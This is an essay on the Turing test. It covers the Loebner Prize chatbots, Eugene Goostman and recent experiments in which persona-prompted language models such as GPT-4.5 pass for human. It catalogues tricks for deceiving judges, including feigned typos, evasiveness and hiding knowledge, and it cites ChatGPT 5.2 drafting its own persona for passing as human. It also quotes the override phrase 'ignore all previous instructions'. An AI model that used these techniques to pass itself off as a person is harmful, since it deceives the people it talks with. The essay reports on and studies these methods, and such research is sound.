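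PC Therapist's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is really a style. It worked much like ELIZA. When a judge mentioned the weather and said she was ready for some fun, it produced a stock line about the weather and then asked why she needed to tell it that she was ready for some fun. Some of its replies contained stray characters that looked like typing errors. Given the topic, a judge could take nonsense as whimsy and a reply that happened to be apt as a sign of wit. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse". He thought it an elegant exploitation of a loophole and said Weintraub deserved to win.

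The ban on trickery also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber told him that this broke the rules, he suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke them. The rules were also hard to apply. The referees spent some time discussing what someone might naturally say about Washington to a stranger on a plane. They decided that asking whether the city's zoo had many marmosets was acceptable, but asking whether the city had many was odd. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher quoted by Zimmer (1992), objected that the more you restrict the question, the harder it is to tell whether something is intelligent.

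### Shieber's springs and Loebner's reply

Shieber argued that a technology prize works only if its purpose is clear and its goal lies just beyond what engineers can do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever got highest off the ground. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil within a year, so the next entrants bring bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Robert Epstein had said much the same about AI after watching the 1991 contest, which he organised.

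Loebner replied that people had time for long-term work because they could rely on the prize being offered every year. Primitive winners didn't worry him, since they would encourage others to do better. He added that research on springs might have been useful in itself, and might have eased the pain Mozart complained of after a long coach journey. Mainly, he wanted to develop Turing's test itself, which people had discussed for decades without running one. In a 2003 letter to Salon, he called the test "one measure" of intelligence.

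The early results support Shieber's argument. PC Therapist won the first three Loebner Prize contests, as Gonçalves notes, and won again in 1995. Its nominal topic in 1992 was "men vs. women". A reliable prize gives people time to make a fundamental advance, but last year's winner has little reason to attempt one. Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop the contest. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because whoever won the grand prize would end the contest and be owed the $100.

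Loebner's point about developing the test is stronger. The contests exposed weaknesses in the design that nobody would have found by discussing it. In 1995, the organisers dropped the restriction on topics, and the programs did considerably worse. But the organisers also changed the judges, all of whom now worked in the computer industry, many as journalists, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the freer questions. The programs also failed to fool the judges at the Science Museum in London in 2001 (de Aenlle, *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, 2001).

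### What the builders learned

Jason Hutchens, a programmer, set out to show that the contest was badly designed by winning it with a month's work. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) describes how he prepared for the 1996 contest by reading the transcripts of earlier ones. He found that word-for-word repetition was the most obvious sign of a program, and that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. He also used notes by Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994 and lost in 1995. Whalen had noticed that judges asked things nobody would ask a stranger, ignored topics the program offered, and minded a non sequitur less than "I don't know".

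Whalen's own program played a university cleaner accused of stealing a radio. The character could barely read and worked nights, so he knew nothing about books, newspapers or evening television. The program could produce plenty of replies about the radio, but when a judge asked whether the cleaner was taking Pepto, a stomach remedy, it replied that he never stole anything in his life, apparently because it had connected "taking" with theft. When the conversation moved away from the story, the program soon fell back on "Huh?" and "Beats me".

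Hutchens's main entry, HeX, tried a series of methods in order:

1. It looked for keywords and used a prepared reply that it hadn't used before.
2. It checked for the usual traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke.
3. It asked a second program, MegaHAL, for a sentence and used it if it contained enough of the judge's keywords.
4. It turned the judge's own sentence into a non sequitur, using one of hundreds of templates.

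If everything else failed, HeX might accuse the judge of bad grammar. MegaHAL, which Hutchens entered separately, recorded which words tended to follow each pair of words in its training text and used those records to build sentences. He trained it partly on old Loebner transcripts. Its output was usually nonsense, so he had it open by saying that it was "a bit crazy" and liked to say weird things.

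In the second step, the questions that ought to expose a program became cues for prepared wit. HeX apparently did what Hutchens hoped. His paper predates the result, but *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists him as the programmer of the 1996 winner. The win supports his complaint about the contest, but it doesn't show which of his tricks worked, since nobody tested HeX with one of them removed.

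Hutchens also disliked having to fake human typing. Judges could watch each message appear letter by letter, so his program had to imitate a person's typing speed, pauses for thought and errors. An earlier contestant had made his program type so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, a program that connected to TinyMUDs, text-based online worlds, just as a human player would. Foner's *What's an Agent, Anyway?* uses Julia as its leading example of a software agent. Julia's sentence analysis was barely more complicated than ELIZA's, but Mauldin spent four years developing his conversation software through constant contact with players, and entered the first three Loebner contests with it. A player who kept asking Julia who "Fuzzy" (Mauldin's nickname) was would get different, playful-sounding answers: first that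 he was her Amway representative, then that she didn't know and just followed him around, then that he was the world's third greatest hacker.

As a student at University College Dublin, Mark Humphrys rewrote ELIZA with an abusive personality and called it MGonz. In 1989 he let it answer messages sent to his account on BITNET, a network that linked universities, rather than testing it on judges. *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) reports that a stranger at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for an hour and a half. MGonz insulted him, asked about his sex life and refused to believe the answers. It had no memory and responded only to the latest message. Brian Christian explains in *Mind vs. Machine* (2011) that this was enough because argument is "stateless", since each retort need only answer the one before.

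The stranger had plenty of evidence that he was talking to a program. He complained that he seemed to be talking to a robot that repeated everything, and then guessed that Humphrys had assigned stock phrases to certain keys. Just as he was growing suspicious, MGonz told him that Paris was a beautiful city, because the word "new" was on its list of holiday words, and he remarked that it had finally said something different. As with the BBN vice-president and ELIZA, nobody had told him that he might be talking to a machine. Several other people who stumbled on MGonz backed off at once, and friends who knew about it soon got bored, so the famous conversation is the best of many. Humphrys concludes that programs without intelligence have passed the Turing test often enough to show that passing it proves nothing. One angry stranger is too little evidence for that conclusion, though he was clearly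 easier to fool because he wasn't expecting a machine.

The builders disagreed about how long replies should be. Hutchens made his long. Jake Kaufman, who wrote a flirtatious chatbot called Jenny18 for internet chat rooms, told Humphrys that bots that wrote full paragraphs weren't believable because people mostly type short remarks. Both may have been right, since contest judges expect more effort than strangers in a chat room do. They agreed that bots should avoid repetition, and Kaufman wrote 500 ways for Jenny18 to say that it hadn't understood.

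The table lists the main tricks, each with a question that would expose it in programs of this kind. Weintraub proposed the gibberish and the repeated question, and the other questions are illustrations.

| Trick | What the judge infers | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbed or whimsical character (PARRY, PC Therapist, MegaHAL) | The odd replies are part of the personality | "You mentioned a racetrack. What happened there, and why did it upset you?" |
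| A character who knows little (Whalen's cleaner) | He is uneducated, so gaps are natural | Something any cleaner knows: "Would you mop a floor before or after sweeping it?" |
| Repeating the judge's words (ELIZA, PC Therapist) | My partner is listening | Type gibberish and see whether it comes back |
| A prepared story or a change of subject (PARRY, Whalen's cleaner) | My partner has a life and interests | Ask for a detail that the author is unlikely to have written |
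| Many versions of the same answer (Julia, HeX) | Nobody scripted this | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers |
| Insults (MGonz) | I have made somebody angry | "What did I say that annoyed you?" |
| Slow typing and errors (HeX) | Somebody is at the keyboard | None. The organisers can show only finished messages, after a fixed delay |

Most of these questions require the program to connect one part of the conversation with another, which a person of almost any age or temperament can do. The 1991 rules made several of these questions hard or impossible to ask. The organisers can remove the effect of typing without any question, because they control how the judges see the text.

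### Eugene Goostman and the claim of a pass

The most famous of these personas was Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In June 2014, at a contest held by the University of Reading at the Royal Society in London, the program of that name convinced ten of the 30 judges (33 per cent) that it was human. *About That Turing Test Win* (Weaver, 2014) quotes the university's press release, which announced that a computer had passed the 65-year-old test "for the very first time". If two of those ten judges had decided otherwise, the program would have fallen short of 30 per cent.

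The organisers took that threshold from Turing's prediction for about the year 2000. Aaronson, in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, objects that Turing never made that figure the condition for passing. He gives far more weight to Turing's sample dialogue, in which the witness discusses Mr Pickwick and Christmas, because it shows a quite different standard of conversation. Goostman did what Turing had predicted, fourteen years late, but the prediction was supposed to indicate how far machines had advanced, and a program could reach the figure without that advance.

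Slate (2014) describes how Goostman fooled judges. The program understood nothing of the conversation and responded to little beyond the odd keyword, such as "Manchester" or "doctor". The rest of its output was prewritten text, and the more of it the program could deliver without seeming rude, the less time the judge had to ask questions. Its persona as a young foreigner lowered expectations further, because the judge could attribute ignorant answers to age and clumsy ones to writing in a second language.

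Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* calls this background a crutch and an insult, because plenty of 13-year-olds and people who speak English as a second language can hold a conversation. The criticism is fair to apply to the judges too. A boy of that age might know nothing about British politics, but he could explain what he had just said. The judges who believed in Goostman seem to have let its age excuse incoherence as well as ignorance.

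### Humans mistaken for machines

In 1991, Cynthia Clay answered questions about Shakespeare for the judges in Boston, and three of the ten (two, by Epstein's count) decided that she was a computer. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Researchers now call mistaking a human for a machine the confederate effect, because the human witnesses in such contests are called confederates. At the 2003 Loebner contest, each of the two confederates received a rating of "definitely a machine" from two judges.

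To know how human a program seemed, we need to compare its score with those of real people facing the same judges, because judges sometimes mistake people for programs too. In the 1991 contest, PC Therapist passed for human with five of ten judges, while Clay, who was human, passed with seven. Across the whole contest, the judges made both mistakes at similar rates, calling a program human in 8 of 60 verdicts (13 per cent) and a human a program in 3 of 20 (15 per cent).

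Mistaking a human for a program can also lead a judge to mistake a program for a human. The 1991 judges had been told that at least two of the terminals were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were. Any judge who followed the instructions and classed Clay, one of the two humans, as a machine therefore had to class a program as human. Shieber thinks that this may account for one or two of the eight errors in the programs' favour, and Epstein conceded that it could have happened in two cases. When a judge compares one program directly with one human, each mistake entails the other, so the 20 psychiatrists who misidentified PARRY also took a hospitalised patient for a computer program. When the chatbot Suzette won the 2010 Loebner Prize, one judge preferred it to a human. Its maker, posting as skwilcox, suggested in *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*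 that the judge had confused himself.

Human witnesses also had to work on how they came across. Hutchens read an article by the human witness rated most human in the 1994 contest, who attributed this to being moody, irritable and openly rude to the judges. Clay, by contrast, had answered the questions well. If judges treat knowledge as a sign of a machine and bad temper as a sign of a person, a programmer has good reason to build an ignorant, bad-tempered program, and improving its knowledge of Shakespeare might lower its score.

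Goostman's 33 per cent also needs to be compared with how often the judges at the Royal Society recognised the humans as human. If they recognised nearly all of them, the program was still far from passing for a person. If they mistook a third of them for machines, the gap was only half as wide, partly because some people did not seem human enough.

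## Can people tell today's chatbots from humans in conversation?

Goostman's score at the Royal Society was hard to interpret without knowing how often the human witnesses were judged human. A three-party test provides that comparison, because an interrogator who picks the machine as the human also rejects a real person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran 1,023 such games for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Most of their machines were large language models, which learn to write from vast amounts of human text and, unlike ELIZA or Goostman, can answer nearly any question fluently. Whether people could spot a machine depended heavily on its instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to write like an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games. Without those instructions, they picked it in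 36 per cent.

### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people, older on average, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question two witnesses in side-by-side conversations, using messages of up to 300 characters, and then said which witness was human, how sure they were, and why. A typical conversation had only eight messages, counting both sides.

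Instant replies would have revealed which participants were machines, so the software delayed each one according to the length of the messages. In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the human participants' instructions, a description of the interface and some recent news. A persona prompt added a character to play and a way of writing. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand, and this persona did best with GPT-4.5 and with LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta. The controls were ELIZA, running the DOCTOR script, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given only the basic prompt.

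The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine | Prolific | Students | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% | 23% |
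| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against Prolific participants and 74 of 107 against students. Overall, it won 185 of 254 games, or 72.8 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. No interrogator played against it more than once, so a few gullible people can't have produced the result.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. Interrogators choosing at random would also produce a 50 per cent win rate, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so they were evidently paying some attention. The criterion is lenient when there are few games. LLaMa passed among the students with a win rate of 45 per cent, because a shortfall of that size in 108 games could be chance. GPT-4.5's result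 is much stronger because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups.

Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human about as often as GPT-4o. Some were probably careless, but many chose ELIZA because it didn't behave like the AI systems they knew. One wrote that an AI wouldn't be so rude. By 2025, people were so used to obliging chatbots that a program could seem human just by dodging questions and never trying to help.

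### Three times as long

Five minutes isn't long to question two people at once, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games on Prolific in which everyone had to talk for fifteen minutes. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

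Both language models passed again, but the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa and ELIZA both scored lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific, where they had won 65 and 27 per cent. Either drop could be chance, though both are what we would expect if more time helped. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent on the same website, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so we can't tell which was responsible.

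### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who would ask for sums, chess moves and sonnets. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of conversations. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they simply asked the witness whether it was human. (A game could fall into several of these categories.)

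Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Neither was the most popular approach. In 1991, Weintraub suggested gibberish as a way to unmask his own program, and it may still work, but the people who thought of it may also have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about falling in love, for example, so they can describe it convincingly.

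Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27 per cent), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many had only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were more accurate when they relied on how a witness handled questions, such as answering with another question, or on a witness's ignorance of something that any AI should know. To pass as a person, a machine now has to hide how much it knows. Turing had expected the opposite problem for a man pretending to be a machine, whose bad arithmetic would expose him.

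The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) includes the verdicts from some example games. One interrogator was 87 per cent confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it had "human vibes", while the actual human had "human imitation vibes". Another picked ELIZA with the same confidence, explaining that they hoped a real human wouldn't be as hostile as the other witness, who was in fact human. Other interrogators had chosen ELIZA because it was rude, so rudeness could count for or against a witness, depending on the interrogator.

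The students were better interrogators than the Prolific participants, partly because they asked more questions about logic and maths, but they also did better with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared. One possible reason is that they were looking for a fellow student and could ask about local slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more than two-thirds of the time.

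### Can tricks alone win a three-party test?

Jones and Bergen consider whether the models passed by superficial tricks, such as using grammar and vocabulary that people don't associate with AI. They accept that the interrogators' attention to style partly supports this idea, but they don't think such tricks can fully explain the result. To win more than half its games, a machine must seem more human than half of the real people it meets. They conclude that models might fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

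Comparing a machine directly with a human makes the test harder only if the interrogator compares them on something that matters. Suppose that interrogators assume the more casual writer is the human and guess at random when both write alike. Suppose also that 60 per cent of human witnesses write casually. A machine that always writes casually will beat all of the formal humans (40 per cent of games) and half of the casual ones (30 per cent), so it will win 70 per cent of games. If the same machine always writes formally, it will lose to every casual human and beat half of the formal ones, so it will win only 20 per cent. The casual machine is judged to be human more often than the people it is paired with, but the interrogators have compared them only on how casually they write.

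To explain GPT-4.5's success, Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly. A machine can therefore beat real people by doing better than them on either count. The human witnesses were also trying to be convincing, but unlike GPT-4.5, they weren't given the best of five tested ways of writing. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. It would be useful to test this, because any lead the model kept over humans with the same instructions couldn't come from the choice of role.

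Real interrogators notice more than style. ELIZA could be rude and evasive, but it lost 77 per cent of its five-minute games and 83 per cent of the longer ones, presumably because it couldn't keep up its end of a conversation. To win, a machine needs to understand the questions well enough to answer as a plausible person would, so in this sense Jones and Bergen are right that tricks alone weren't enough.

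But ability alone wasn't enough either. Both prompts instructed GPT-4.5 to pass for human, yet it won 36 per cent of its games with one and 73 per cent with the other, which gave it a persona. Changing the prompt roughly doubled its score without improving the model, so the interrogators' verdict seems open to manipulation. It is less clear how much of the gain came from surface features. The persona prompt gave the model a character as well as a slangy way of writing, which will have changed what it said as well as how it said it. Separating the two effects would require testing the same character with and without the slang.

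Jones and Bergen defend the pass by pointing out that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are fair replies to anyone who says that a prompted model didn't really pass, but they don't show that the manner was less of a trick.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from these games. The table shows how often each judge picked the right witness. The human figures come from the original interrogators' verdicts on the same games.

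| Judge | Models without persona | Models with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 93% | 58% |

The persona lowered all three judges' accuracy by about 30 points or more. It had little effect on GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in the wording and was right about 89 per cent of the pairs overall. This suggests that the persona hid the differences that people notice but left others that software could still measure. GPTZero recognised ELIZA in only 59 per cent of pairs, while Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised it every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. Opus and GPT-5.5 had an advantage, since both came out after the models they were judging and may have been trained on text by those models.

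Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. They would have picked it about half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person, so it wasn't indistinguishable from one. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ too, and that some humans would regularly beat others at seeming human. That's a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass, but it means that a high score measures how persuasive a witness is, not how closely it resembles an ordinary person.

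### Tests with one witness

In a two-party test the interrogator has no human to compare with the machine, so the machine's score needs to be compared with the score for real people. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a public online test of this kind run by Jones and Bergen. Interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 66 per cent for real people, 22 per cent for ELIZA and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a test with 500 participants and a five-minute limit, in which GPT-4 scored 54 per cent, real people 67 per cent and ELIZA 22 per cent. The title's claim is based on GPT-4's score being close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Real people still scored 13 points higher than GPT-4, although with about 100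 conversations per group a gap of that size could just about be due to chance.

GPT-4o later reached 77 per cent in a two-party test with a persona prompt, but won only 21 per cent in the three-party test without one. Both the format and the prompt changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the persona. But it shows why a claim that a model "passes the Turing test" means little unless the test and prompt are specified.

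*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest experiment of this kind, an online game run by the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs that attracted more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted with a stranger for two minutes, usually exchanging four or five short messages a side, and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Players were right in 68 per cent of games. They took the stranger for a person in 40 per cent of chats with bots and 73 per cent of chats with humans. The gap would probably have been wider if some players hadn't pretended to be bots for fun.

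The company gave its bots many of the excuses that earlier chatbots had used. One prompt described Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who makes spelling mistakes, never uses capital letters, is bad at maths and refuses to answer factual questions. Other bots could use local news and weather, because players liked to ask about them. The software delayed replies to imitate typing, and some bots left the chat if a player offended them.

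Watching for spelling mistakes seems to have made players worse at spotting bots. In 26,000 chats in which somebody commented on spelling, players identified only 54.7 per cent of bots, compared with 60 per cent overall. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players took errors as proof that they were talking to a person. Questions about religion, personal opinions and relationships made almost no difference. Players did better in about 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts, identifying 68 per cent of bots, perhaps because the bots' information was out of date.

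### Tests in which interrogators caught the machine

In two earlier three-party tests, by contrast, interrogators usually identified the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators sat in a separate room, talked to a human and to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo on two laptops, and took as long as they liked. They identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to find out how often a human impostor succeeds. Interrogators identified the man in only 16 of 37 games, so the men were far better impostors than the machine. In a smaller test by Restrepo Echavarría, which Temtsin and colleagues also describe, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

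Temtsin and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that time limits may explain why models passed elsewhere. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide between human and machine, but the length of a game had no detectable effect on accuracy, and the few interrogators who decided within five minutes were all correct. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games were also longer than the typical game in Temtsin and colleagues' New Zealand study, and the models still passed.

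The prompt is a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language", use no more than two sentences and seldom ask questions. They also told it to make frequent grammatical mistakes, which doesn't fit with formal language, and to wait before answering. A language model can't delay its reply by writing text, so unless the chat software added a pause, the answers would have arrived suspiciously fast. GPT-4o, which had no persona, lost 79 per cent of its games in Jones and Bergen's study, so it isn't surprising that an older model with a stiff manner did worse. The laboratory may have mattered too, because people who have come to a quiet room, practised with the software and can take all the time they want are likely to try harder than people doing paid tasks at home. The two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference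 contributed.

### A test in Finnish

Everyday spoken Finnish is very different from written Finnish, and models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore expected Finns to identify ChatGPT 5.2 more easily than Americans had identified its predecessors. In their game, each judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and said which was which before asking the next question. In the 36 final verdicts, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

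The model therefore passed by the researchers' criterion, contrary to their prediction, but the test was small. If we leave out the undecided verdicts, the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds. Segersven and Henttonen also didn't test a weak program like ELIZA, which would have shown whether the judges could detect one. Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges asked a median of only five questions. The software also made the model match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

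In 23 of the question rounds, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one round, a judge took the answer with a missing comma and a slangy verb form to be the human's, but the model had written it. The person's answer was tidier and advised their ten-year-old self to buy Bitcoin at 18. The judges' rule was reasonable, since language had been the most reliable giveaway in earlier experiments where people from one social group tried to pass as members of another. It failed here because the model could produce casual Finnish on demand and many of the humans didn't bother to use it.

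Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt for its own persona. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, imperfect sentences, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes evasive, and it warned against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. Jones and Bergen had concluded from their results that models can't easily work out how to seem human without explicit guidance. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, at least when asked, so a model's maker may not need to know which tricks work.

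### Speech gives more away

People did much better when they could hear the machine. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short conversations in English and Chinese between volunteers and nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly 400 people listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. They took the voice systems for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, and real people for human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

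The listeners could not ask questions, which should have made their task harder. People who only read conversations seem to do badly. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that participants reading transcripts of other people's Turing tests judged GPT-4 to be more human than the actual humans. The voices must therefore have carried clues that text leaves out. Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities and found that the systems came close to humans in logic, memory and pronunciation but fell short in rhythm, stress and emotion. The systems rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. They also agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, and might respond with absurd enthusiasm to, for instance, a plan to spend five days in Korea.

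Most of these are surface features, and in this test they made the machines easier to identify. Engineers can probably fix many of them, and the study tested systems from 2025. In the text experiments, a few lines of instructions had been enough to fix such features.

Li and colleagues also tested nine AI models as judges of the recordings. The models were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for humans, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63 per cent. About a third of the test recordings were human conversations, a third were conversations with voice systems, and a third were scripted dialogues read out by speech software. A judge who always answered "machine" would therefore have scored 67 per cent, higher than any of the AI judges and only six points below the humans. Several AI judges tended to answer "human" instead. OpenAI's audio model called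 nearly everything human, so it correctly identified 96 per cent of the human conversations but almost none of the scripted dialogues.

Li and colleagues trained an automated judge that did far better. They first taught a model to score recordings on the 18 qualities as people had, then fed those scores into a simple classifier. It was right 96 per cent of the time overall and 93 per cent of the time on the scripted dialogues, a type absent from its training data.

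### Do experience and expertise help?

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with chatbots helps people recognise them. In San Diego and on Prolific, neither frequent use nor self-reported knowledge of language models correlated with accuracy, and Jones and Bergen found the same in the fifteen-minute games. But in the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. In Jones and Bergen's public test of GPT-4, people who knew more about language models or had more practice at the game also tended to be more accurate.

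Feedback may explain part of the difference. Players in the public test learned after every game whether they had been talking to a machine, so they could find out which clues worked. Participants in the later three-party study were not told between rounds. People who chat with an AI assistant every day get no practice at spotting one posing as a human, and may wrongly conclude that AI is polite and spells correctly. The Finnish judges who trusted slang had probably drawn a similar conclusion, since 83 per cent of the people who signed up for their test used language models.

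Jones and Bergen left it to later work to test judges who are experts in AI or psychology, and conversations that last an hour or more. Some smaller studies have used other kinds of knowledgeable judges. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In an experiment reported in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, all acting as both judges and witnesses, and the models still sometimes passed for human.

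Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a machine could impersonate the lead author to people who knew him. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, a personality profile and access to ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners for up to ten minutes and decided which was him. They picked him over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the partners were the model and a human friend impersonating him, and they picked the model in 7. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The task is hard even without a machine. In games played by groups of three human friends, the interrogator identified the right one in only 17 of 30 rounds. The rules helped the impostors by making everyone discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and by barring questions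 about shared memories.

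## Which mental shortcuts do the tricks exploit?

Most of the tricks that fool judges depend on habits that work well between people. Listeners assume that a reply means something, and look for the meaning when it isn't obvious. They are polite to whoever is helping them. They also have ideas about how people and machines write, which they rarely get to check. The evidence on these habits is uneven. The classic demonstration that listeners supply meaning that a reply lacks used only ten students, and a researcher who repeated the best-known experiment on politeness to computers with a larger group did not reproduce its result. Researchers have tested ideas about machine writing much more thoroughly, on thousands of people.

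### Making sense of random answers

Garfinkel's counsellor, whose random yes-or-no answers people took for advice, is still the purest case of listeners supplying all the meaning themselves. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019) reports that ten undergraduates, who thought the Department of Psychiatry was running the study, each asked about ten questions. A table of random numbers had fixed the answers in advance, half of them yes and half no.

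All ten got through the exchange without difficulty and could summarise the advice afterwards. One, a Jewish student dating a girl who wasn't Jewish, suspected that his father disapproved. The counsellor told him to stop seeing her, then two questions later told him to carry on even if his father's permission seemed insincere. The student was surprised, but supposed that the counsellor didn't know what his father was like. He later asked whether the couple should tell their future children about the religious difference or let them believe that their parents had always shared one religion. The counsellor said no. The student took this to mean that they shouldn't let the children believe it, and agreed because the children ought to know. He apparently didn't notice that "no" could also have meant not telling them. Looking back, he said that the answers were perhaps "what I would have expected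 from someone who fully understood the situation."

Another student was failing physics. The counsellor first told him that he could get his degree, had enough incentive and could improve his study habits. Later, the counsellor said that he wouldn't improve them, wouldn't get the degree and should leave university. The student took the later answers as the final judgement. By the end he thought it "rather foolish" to keep working for a degree, and reasoned that he didn't need one anyway because he wanted to be an inventor.

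Garfinkel called this way of thinking the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A listener treats each reply as a sign of an underlying pattern, here the counsellor's view of the problem, and then uses the supposed pattern to interpret the reply. Because each supports the other, almost any answer can fit. If an answer was incomplete, the students waited for later ones to explain it. If two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or didn't know the details, or that they had phrased the question badly. Sometimes they reinterpreted their question to fit the answer. They also credited the counsellor with their own words. A student who asked whether to come to school every night to study, and heard "no", reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.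 All of the students were surprised to learn how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

Suspicion gave the students limited protection. Some suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on their suspicion, and many saw sense in the answers anyway. Those who were suspicious still saw a pattern, because they read the answers as signs of deceit, and they found it very hard to grasp that the answers had nothing to do with their questions. Their doubts faded when an answer made good sense, and were least likely to last when the answers agreed with what they already thought. A program that agrees with its user would therefore get less scrutiny than one that doesn't, even if it understands no more.

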